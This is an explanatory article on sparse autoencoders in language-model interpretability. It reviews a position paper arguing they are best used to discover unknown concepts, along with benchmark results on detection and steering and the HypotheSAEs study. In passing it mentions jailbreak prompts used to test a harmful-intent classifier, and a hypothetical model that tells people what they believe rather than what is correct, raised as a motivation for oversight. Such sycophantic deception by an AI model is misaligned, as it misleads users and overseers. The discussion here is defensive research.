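# Kenny Peng's case for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts

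## What sparse autoencoders do and what Peng and his co-authors argue

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that breaks the internal numbers of another network into parts a person can read. Since 2023, researchers have trained SAEs on language models, hoping to see which concepts a model is using. Many of the results disappointed them. Simpler methods often did as well or better on tasks like detecting a given concept in a text or making a model express one, and in 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave its SAE research a lower priority. In June 2025, Kenny Peng and four other computer scientists argued that these failures are limited to tasks where the concept is specified beforehand, and that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts.

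Kenny Peng and Rajiv Movva contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Jon Kleinberg, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg. All five worked at Cornell or at the University of California, Berkeley. A revised version, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, appeared in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The five have a stake in the argument, because one of their main examples of success is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) presented in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* a few months before the paper's first version.

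### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model encodes each word or text as a list of numbers called a representation, or usually an embedding when it encodes a whole text. Inside the model, many of these numbers are the outputs of neurons, the network's basic units. Looking at what activates each neuron often fails to explain the model, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, requests sent to web servers, and Korean text.

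The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to squeeze five properties into two numbers. When all five were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was usually absent, the network stored extra ones as overlapping directions, meaning fixed proportions between the two numbers. The overlap causes some interference, but not much, because rare properties seldom occur together. It also makes each number harder for a person to interpret, since the number now reflects several properties.

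Training can also produce neurons that respond to several patterns for reasons other than a shortage of room. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common patterns, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that fires for two.

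Newer work has made neurons look more promising as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each word's representation separately) give as sparse a description of the model's computation as SAE features do. About a hundred neurons were enough to control behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron generalising across related patterns. These findings weaken the original reason for training SAEs on a model's inner layers. They have less bearing on embeddings, where the individual numbers have no special significance, as Elhage and colleagues point out for words.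 One could scramble the axes and adjust the next set of weights to match without changing what the model does.

### How the network works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns a representation x into a list z with one entry per feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. In the version that Movva and colleagues use, the formulas are:

z = ReLU(TopK(W(x − b) + c))

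x̂ = Vz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

W and V are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. W(x − b) + c gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds the results. The loss is the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one, and training adjusts the weights over many texts to reduce this distance.

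Movva and colleagues use the headline "I Was Surprised At The Largest Buyer Of Elections In My State" as an illustration. To keep the sums short, we can assume that its embedding has only three numbers, (0.9, 0.1, 0.7). We can also assume that the SAE has six features, of which two may be active, that the offsets are zero, and that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
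|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | (1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Politics | (0, 0, 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Startling animal stories | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.62 | 0 |
| Animals | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Food | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.34 | 0 |
| Question to the reader | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.46 | 0 |

The decoder computes 0.9 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.9, 0, 0.7). Only the middle number is off, by 0.1, so the loss is 0.01. The names in the table are for the reader's convenience, because a real SAE's columns are only numbered.

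Real SAEs vary widely in size. Movva and colleagues trained two on headline embeddings of 1,536 numbers each, one with 256 features, 8 of them active per headline, and one with 32 features, 4 of them active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The total number of features and the number active at once control how specific the concepts are. An SAE for restaurant reviews might have a single feature for price if it has 16 features in total, but separate high prices from low ones if it has 32. With more active features per review, it might also pick up a niche detail such as the number of exclamation marks. Past some point, extra features become redundant or uninterpretable.

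Instead of TopK, earlier SAEs added a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of all feature strengths, which pushed most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty also shrinks strengths that should stay large and that its weight needs tuning, whereas TopK sets the number of active features directly. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features became "dead", meaning they stopped activating altogether during training. Gao and colleagues cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term to reactivate dead features.

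The loss doesn't measure whether people can interpret the features. The hope is that they can because language is sparse. Any one headline expresses a tiny fraction of the concepts people have words for, so a few active features should rebuild it best when the features correspond to concepts. In practice they often do, but Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited features and only one active at a time could rebuild every input perfectly and reveal no structure. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that the features mean anything, so someone has to inspect them.

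### How a feature gets its name

Because there can be thousands or millions of features, a language model usually describes them. In autointerpretation, the model reads texts that activate a feature strongly alongside texts that do not, and describes the difference. Movva and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten texts with high activation and ten with low activation. The high-activation texts included a headline about rescuers who went to help a hurt dog and found "A Big Surprise", and the low-activation texts included one about cable packages. GPT-4o described the feature as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

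The researchers then had GPT-4o propose three candidate names per feature, and a cheaper model judged whether each name applied to each of 100 high-activation and 100 low-activation texts. Precision is the share of texts fitting the name that are high-activation texts, and recall is the share of high-activation texts that fit the name. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, and the researchers kept the name with the highest score. If a name fits 80 of the high-activation texts and 10 of the low-activation ones, precision is 80/90, recall is 80/100, and F1 is about 0.84.

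Among the other scoring methods, the oldest is simulation, in which a model predicts from the name alone how strongly the feature will respond to each word, and the predictions are correlated with the real activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes it as part of a typical pipeline. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced cheaper tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, a model decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of naming a million features at $200.

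A bad name for a feature can still score well. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The name "stop" covers every such case, so it scores well on a test that favours recall, but it also covers many sentences where the feature doesn't activate. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the examples that activate a feature most strongly produces names that are too narrow, while sampling evenly across all strengths can produce names that are too vague. The F1 test for headlines takes even its low-activation texts from those that activate the feature a little, so it doesn't measure how well the name fits the much larger number of texts where the feature is at zero.

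### The argument

Peng and colleagues sort the published results by whether the concept is an input to the task or an output. The disappointing results come from tasks where it is an input. In probing, a researcher starts with a concept and labelled examples, then trains a simple classifier to detect the concept, as Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) did in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In steering, the researcher also starts with a concept and tries to make the model's output show it. Sparse autoencoders have succeeded when the concept is an output, as when a researcher has headlines and click counts and wants to learn which concepts are associated with clicks, or has a model that writes rhyming couplets and wants to learn what is active inside it before it writes the rhyme.

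A concept is "unknown" here when the researcher cannot say beforehand which concept answers the question. The headline researcher knows what surprise is, but not that surprise, out of thousands of possibilities, is the concept to look at. This definition makes the claim more modest than the word "discovery" suggests, since an SAE does not have to find an idea that is new to humanity. It also means that the same feature can serve either kind of task.

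SAEs can do badly at working with known concepts and well at discovering unknown ones, mostly because the alternative methods differ. Someone who already has a concept and labelled examples can train a classifier on the full representation for exactly that concept, while an SAE, whose training never involved it, may offer only a rough match. Someone who wants a model to write about a topic can ask it to. Neither method is available until the concept has been identified.

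Other methods of finding candidate concepts include word counts and topic models (programs that group documents by theme), but these return lists of words or documents that a person still has to interpret. A language model can read examples and propose concepts directly, but Movva and colleagues object that it can take in only a few examples at a time, though this limit shifts as models improve. An SAE produces a finite list of fairly precise candidates covering the whole dataset, and researchers can then use ordinary statistics to find those that correlate with the outcome. Precision matters because if the feature for "rabbit" also responded to every other animal, its activity before a line ending in "rabbit" would be weak evidence that the model had planned the rhyme.

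The last step of the argument is that a feature can suggest a useful hypothesis even if it detects a concept unreliably. Suppose a feature responds to only 60% of the headlines that mention surprise. It is a poor detector of surprise, but it may still lead the researcher to the idea of surprise. The researcher can then test that idea without the SAE, by having people or a language model mark which headlines mention surprise and comparing click rates on headlines that were not used in the search. For a claim about a model's inner workings, the corresponding check is to intervene on the feature and see whether the output changes.

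Part of this has a mathematical form. Call S the gap in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that

|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ δ

Here δ is 1 minus the smaller of precision and recall, divided by a number that is close to 1 when the concept and the feature are both rare. So a faithful name for a predictive feature must itself be predictive. But the guarantee is loose. With precision and recall both at 0.8, δ is at least 0.2, so for a feature whose own gap is 0.2, the bound doesn't guarantee that the named concept is predictive at all. The main evidence for that has to come from the test on fresh data.

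That test exposes proposed concepts that do not predict the outcome, but it cannot reveal concepts that the SAE never proposed or whose features were too unreliable for the statistical analysis to select. As Peng and his co-authors argue, unreliability therefore does less harm in discovery than in detection, but it can still cause researchers to miss concepts.

The uses they propose all start with a question that has no ready list of answers. In auditing, existing studies vary a job applicant's race or gender and watch how a language model's hiring decision changes, but an SAE could find other influences that nobody thought to vary. In fairness research, it could show how a model stereotypes different groups. For medicine, they suggest searching patient records for symptoms that predict outcomes, and for social science, studying how talk about immigration in Congress has changed and what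 judges draw on from bail hearings. Several of these uses address a gap between prediction and explanation. Models that take in raw text often predict better than models built on factors people have thought to write down, and Peng and his co-authors want to find out where the extra accuracy comes from, including whether it rests on something illegitimate.

### What changed between the two versions

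The June 2025 title was *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The ICML title drops the second half, and with it the advice against using SAEs for detection and steering. The abstract was softened too. In 2025 Peng and his co-authors wrote that "while" SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, they are powerful for discovery; in 2026 they changed "while" to "even if". They also changed "cleanly separates" to "separates" in describing how the distinction divides the negative results from the positive ones. After these small edits, a convincing success at steering would no longer count against the paper's claim, which requires only that SAEs be good at discovery.

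Peng and his co-authors also added a section on alternative views. There are competing positions elsewhere in the literature. One is that SAEs are unnecessary because ordinary neurons will do, and the results of Arora and colleagues point the same way for a model's inner layers. Another is that a language model can propose the concepts by itself from examples. A third comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who looked beyond plain detection to finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, which are tasks close to discovery. They report that simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results there too.

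## Benchmark tests of detecting and steering known concepts

The negative results that Peng and his co-authors set out to explain come mainly from three projects of early 2025. These results are less independent than they look, because the projects overlap in models, SAEs and researchers. All three ran their main tests on Gemma 2, Google's family of open language models, using Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for those models. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda both worked on two of the projects, the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues and DeepMind's own test.

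### Detection

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a headline ran on the front page, or one sentence follows logically from another. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word). They trained the baselines, logistic regression and four other standard methods, on the full representation. For the SAE version, they ranked features by how much their average activation differed between the "yes" and "no" examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on only those.

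Kantamneni and colleagues scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anyone who tries enough SAEs on a task will find one that beats the baselines by luck. To guard against this, they simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and checked whether adding SAEs to the options improved the result on new data. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without SAEs as an option.

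The researchers had expected SAEs to do worse than the baselines under these easy conditions, so they also tried harder ones. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. On eight tasks where the test text differed in kind from the training text, the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature doesn't respond to the French phrase at all.

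When the researchers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its activation on the last token, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines access to the whole text too. Across eight newer SAE designs, any improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on a larger set of concepts, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the automatically generated names of Gemma Scope features, so each had a feature that supposedly stood for it. A language model wrote 144 training texts per concept, and the test texts included misleading examples that used a related word in another sense. The SAE features averaged an AUC of 0.695. Asking a language model whether the concept was present scored 0.929, and a classifier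 that only counted words scored 0.914.

Much of this failure came from the features' names. When Wu and colleagues ignored the names and used the training texts to choose a feature for each concept, the SAE average rose to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. So in many cases the SAE had a feature that detected the concept well but was named something else.

DeepMind tested the detection of a single concept of obvious practical use, harmful intent in a user's request. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying). They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, for instance because they only asked the model to repeat a text in capital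 letters. The team hoped that a classifier built on a few meaningful features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts and would therefore classify unfamiliar prompts more accurately.

Instead, a linear classifier on the full representation generalized better, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single features from the original SAEs could not fit the training prompts. Combinations of about 20 features fitted the training prompts well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

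### Does lost information explain the failures?

Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by the way an SAE works. It computes its features z from the representation x and nothing else, so z cannot hold more information about a concept C than x does:

I(C; z) ≤ I(C; x)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Peng and colleagues go slightly further and conclude that the SAE has *less* information with which to predict the concept. This doesn't necessarily follow, because an SAE can discard a lot of detail about a text and still keep all the information about whether the text mentions dogs.

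To measure how much information about harmful intent the SAE loses, Smith and colleagues trained linear classifiers on its reconstruction of the representation instead of the original. AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction therefore loses relevant information, which matters mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

But the inequality doesn't account for how many examples a classifier needs to use the information. With ten labelled texts and thousands of numbers per text, a classifier can find countless rules that fit all ten, and most of them will fail on new texts. A code with less information can therefore be easier to learn from, if a few of its features represent the concept. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they chose difficult conditions, including scarce data, hoping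 this advantage would outweigh the lost information. It didn't, so lost information is at best part of the explanation.

Feature selection may also contribute to the SAE classifier's poor results. The classifier has to choose 16 features from at least 16,000, and when there are few examples, some will be chosen by chance. A commenter on the same post suggested that even an ideal SAE might do badly, because Gemma may have no feature for logical entailment at the layer tested, or may build a complex concept from many features at once. A classifier that uses the full representation can still combine many weak signals to reach an answer.

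These other explanations are worse for Peng's case than lost information is. A researcher can still get the right idea from a blurred feature, but won't find a concept by reading the list of features if it has no feature of its own. Harmful intent nearly lacked its own feature in the original SAEs, although after extra training on chat data, the best single feature performed nearly as well as the full classifier in some cases. The AxBench result is more encouraging because good features often existed. But many of the names were wrong, which is a danger in discovery because researchers rely on the names to learn what the concepts are. Testing the named concept on fresh data, as Movva and colleagues do, guards against this.

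### Steering

For the steering half of AxBench, Wu and colleagues had Gemma answer ordinary instructions while they steered it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer with an SAE, they added the chosen feature's direction to the model's representation. A language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

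| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Finetunes small edits to representations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Finetunes small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks from examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average representation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
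| SAE | Uses the feature with the concept's name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with labels | Uses the feature that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | Uses the direction that best separates examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Peng and colleagues say prompting leads because developers finetune language models to follow instructions, and mentioning a topic is an easy instruction. The scores are consistent with this explanation. From the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, prompting rose from about 0.71 to 1.07, while the SAE stayed near 0.165. But this doesn't explain why the SAE also lost to difference in means, which uses only labelled examples, not instructions. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 test of unlearning, where the aim is to remove knowledge from a model. In that test, Farrell and colleagues found that SAE features were also less effective than baselines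 at removing knowledge about bioweapons.

The bottom rows of the table show that the linear classifier was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. Evidently, a direction that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily bring that concept into the output.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used this difference to choose features. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes in the model's output. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. To get its output score, they amplified the feature while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the list's top token became.

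Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature that activates on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When the researchers turned it up far enough to have an effect, the model repeated the word "school". A feature for hair, with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, led the model to write a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair. Autointerpretation usually names a feature from the texts that activate it, so the name is a poor guide to what the feature will do in steering.

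Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped features with low output scores. The table compares their results at the strictest threshold with those of Wu and colleagues for the same model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, filtered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
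| SAE, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The filtered SAE beats difference in means at both layers and ReFT-r1 at layer 31. It loses to both kinds of finetuning, and prompting scores about twice as high. Filtering raised the average score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores. These gains are smaller than the near-tripling they report, because their unfiltered SAE already did better than Wu's. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable grader may have caused the difference between the two unfiltered results.

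The filter also discards a feature's concept along with the feature, so the filtered SAE's average covers only the surviving concepts, while the baselines' averages cover all of them. Someone whose concept fails the filter still can't steer with that concept. Combining several features does not reliably help either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ways of ranking features on three tasks and found that using more of the top-ranked features did not consistently improve steering under any of the rankings.

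Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the names. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the others. They removed features with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

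On several forums, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, scoring roughly 0.6. That is well above AxBench's figures for difference in means and for SAEs, but below LoReFT's 0.77 and far below prompting's 1.07. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested prompting with their own labels. Its score improved too, possibly because the labels were simpler, and it still beat the relabelled features. The claim in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" therefore holds for some baselines but not for prompting, the simplest one.

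The match with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen steered at layers 17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31, and kept only the concepts for which they found a well-matched feature. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the feature list without checking how well the features matched. The relabelled features mostly caught up with prompting on the grade for including the concept, so the remaining gap was mainly in fluency and in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research than in production.

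These results weaken the advice against acting on known concepts, which Peng and his co-authors have since dropped from their title. The steering scores of early 2025 were due as much to badly named and badly chosen features as to any limit of SAEs. Prompting is still the stronger method, though. Relabelling features as Jørgensen and Hansen do also takes a large labelled dataset, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they need no labels. Neither steering paper affects the findings on detection. The ICML version of the position paper acknowledges "increasingly positive results" on known concepts, especially where cost matters.

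### The dispute over DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues announced the DeepMind team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority in a post that called the harmful-intent test disheartening but not a sufficient reason by itself. They also considered the failures reported by Wu, Kantamneni and Farrell and their colleagues, and known defects such as features that miss many of the cases they should respond to. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. They kept SAEs as a tool and were most hopeful about using them to debug puzzling behaviour in models.

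Researchers argued about the decision on X, and one of them, Sam Marks, copied the exchange into the comments under the post. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, wrote that unsupervised learning, which works without labels, is the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would find unknown unknowns, represent them crisply, and break a model down completely, and that his team had tested the last two hopes. Finding unknown unknowns "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone", he wrote. Marks doubted that the test was relevant to the other two hopes either, because even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier handle unfamiliar prompts.

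In his next reply, Nanda said that most of the good applications of SAEs were in hypothesis generation and discovery. So one of the people behind the negative results agreed with much of the claim in Peng's paper before it appeared. He leaned towards making discovery the central focus of the field, but saw good arguments on both sides.

Marks put less emphasis on discovery, guessing in a later comment that about 35% of the expected value of interpretability (the whole field, not only SAEs) comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated. He saw more value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolates the part being overseen. For example, one model might tell people what it thinks is correct, while another tells them what it thinks *they* believe is correct. Labelled examples cannot distinguish the two as long as their answers coincide.

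His worked example is SHIFT, a method that he and his colleagues applied to a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. Such a classifier can come to rely on gender. If gender and occupation go together throughout the training data, the classifier has no examples from which to learn one without the other. With SHIFT, a person looks through the features the classifier relies on, judges which ones concern gender, and switches them off. The person already knows about the bias and lacks only the labels to remove it in the usual way.

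SHIFT is hard to fit into Peng's division between known and unknown concepts, because its concept is known and yet an SAE plausibly has an advantage. On Peng's account, baselines outperform SAEs at detection and steering because they have labelled examples or instructions to work from. They lose that advantage when a concept is known but neither is available, so the better dividing line may be whether anyone has the means to act on the concept directly.

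The argument for SHIFT is stronger than the evidence that it works. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies also did well, which made him less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder tasks. Another commenter doubted the problem would come up much in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating the missing data as into interpretability.

Peng and colleagues answer doubts about the value of discovery by arguing that many important questions concern unknowns, including those they raise in auditing and medicine.

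## Studies that use sparse autoencoders to find unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two studies to argue that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts. The first, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts in texts that predict an outcome. In the second, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how a model writes rhymes and adds numbers. HypotheSAEs is easier to judge because its inventors compared it with rival methods on the same data and counted how many of the proposed concepts held up.

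### How HypotheSAEs works

Movva and colleagues start with texts that each have an outcome, such as headlines with click rates, restaurant reviews with star ratings, or speeches in Congress with the speaker's party. They first train an SAE on the embeddings of the texts without using the outcomes, so the features cover whatever varies across the texts. They use 288 features for headlines, 1,024 for reviews and 4,096 for speeches.

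The second step selects the features that predict the outcome, using a regression that minimises

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here N is the number of texts, y is the list of outcomes, Z is a table with each text's feature activations, and β holds one weight per feature. The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Suppose two features respond to complaints about rude waiters. Ranking the features one at a time would select both, but in the regression the second adds little to the prediction once the first is included, so the penalty tends to remove it. Movva and colleagues adjust λ until the number of features left equals the number of hypotheses they want, usually 20. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as party, they use the logistic version of the same regression.

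In the third step, a language model names the selected features, and each name becomes a hypothesis. The results depend heavily on the names. The researchers generated ten names for each of 20 features selected using the reviews. Together, the best-scoring names for each feature explained 76% of the variation in ratings, while the worst-scoring names explained 61%. One feature explained 10% when its name was about disputes over bills and refunds, but only 0.3% when its name was about managers responding to complaints.

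### What the theorem guarantees

Movva and colleagues call S, the gap in outcomes between texts with and without a property, its separation score. Their theorem, which they call a "triangle inequality", limits the difference between a feature's score and its name's score to

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[concept absent], Pr[feature absent])

The proof compares the texts that fit the name with the texts that activate the feature. These groups mostly overlap, and their average outcomes can differ only because of texts in one group but not the other. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so these texts can shift the average by at most 1 minus precision or 1 minus recall, whichever is larger. The same texts also shift the averages for texts where the concept or feature is absent, but by less when both are rare, because those groups are then much larger. The denominator accounts for this second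 shift.

Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.20, its name has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.85, and the smaller of the two probabilities of absence is 0.95. Then δ is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, and the theorem guarantees the named concept a separation of only about 0.04.

Real cases are often worse. The significant headline hypotheses had separations between 0.09 and 0.26. In the naming experiment on reviews, the median F1 score of the best names was 0.79. Precision and recall can't both be higher than F1, so δ is at least 0.21 for a name with that score. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for most features with gaps as small as those for headlines, so the evidence for headlines has to come almost entirely from the held-out test. The theorem is more useful for the reviews, where the largest gaps are about 2.5 stars, or 0.6 when ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

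### Results on held-out texts

Each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of the three datasets. GPT-4o-mini then marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis, and the researchers ran one regression on all 20 sets of marks. They counted a hypothesis as significant if its weight differed from zero at p < 0.0025, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 20.

| Method | How it finds hypotheses | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost on speeches |
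|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Names SAE features that predict the outcome | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | Trains a small network to predict the outcome and names its neurons | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Groups texts into topics and names those that predict the outcome | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | Has a language model propose hypotheses from labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

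HypotheSAEs is fast and cheap because it uses a language model only to name the selected features and check the names. NLParam and HypoGeniC use a model to judge every training text against every hypothesis. On the speeches, they took 15 and 10 hours respectively, while HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes. A version of HypotheSAEs that generates one name per feature and skips the check cost $0.15 and still produced 14 significant hypotheses on the speeches.

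The comparison was mostly fair to the competing methods. Movva and colleagues let them use up to 50 times as much money and time as HypotheSAEs. Even so, this budget limited the two expensive methods to 20,000 training texts, while HypotheSAEs could use 114,000 excerpts from speeches or 200,000 reviews. HypoGeniC also used GPT-4o-mini, its default, to propose hypotheses, while the other methods used the stronger GPT-4o.

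The number of significant hypotheses overstates the number of separate ideas, since six of the 15 for reviews concern bad service or rude staff. Some effects are also tiny. The hypothesis that Republicans talk more about economic growth was significant with a separation of 0.01. Still, HypotheSAEs predicted outcomes better than its rivals, except on star ratings, where HypoGeniC did slightly better. HypoGeniC did so with hypotheses like disappointment with the overall dining experience, which is almost the same as a low rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

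Nobody knows all the right answers for real data, so Movva and colleagues also planted some answers themselves. They marked a Wikipedia article as positive if it belonged to any of the five most common topics in the collection, then tested whether each method could identify those topics. HypotheSAEs matched two exactly, episodes of *The Simpsons* and tropical storms. Its other three topics were close but too broad or too narrow, such as New York State highways instead of roads across the Northeast. Its average F1 score was 0.58, against 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other two methods. On bills in Congress, it led BERTopic by only 0.67 to 0.65, and BERTopic's topics were closer in wording to the planted ones.

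The headline data come from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story. Headlines did better if they mentioned surprise (a separation of 0.16), embarrassing situations (0.16) or photographs and other images (0.26). They did worse if they asked the reader a question (0.12) or described something that helps a community (0.16). Some of these findings refine an earlier result that negative words attract clicks and positive words discourage them. Five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model on the same data predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant.

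For speeches, the benchmark was a well-known list of 300 phrases that mark a speaker as a Republican or a Democrat. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and 28 of those remained significant after they controlled for the phrases. Adding the 33 to the phrases raised AUC from 0.61 to 0.74. The concepts are also easier to interpret than the phrases. "Oil companies" marks Democrats but doesn't show whether the speaker is for or against the companies. The matching hypothesis is that Democrats criticise oil companies. Few people who follow American politics would find that surprising, but it counts as a discovery in Peng's sense because the researchers did not have to think of it first.

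All of these findings are correlations. Upworthy's random assignment shows that one headline drew more clicks than another, but not that surprise was the cause, because two headlines usually differ in several ways. The labels behind the findings come from GPT-4o-mini, whose errors could make a concept look more or less predictive than it is.

The held-out test also can't show what HypotheSAEs missed, but another check by the researchers gives some idea. On headlines, the full set of SAE features predicted clicks worse than the original embeddings, by 0.08 in AUC. So the SAE had already lost some of the information that predicts clicks before the selection and naming steps. Making the SAE larger did not help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines to learn from. On speeches, the SAE lost almost nothing, and the main limit was having only 20 hypotheses.

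### Discoveries inside a language model

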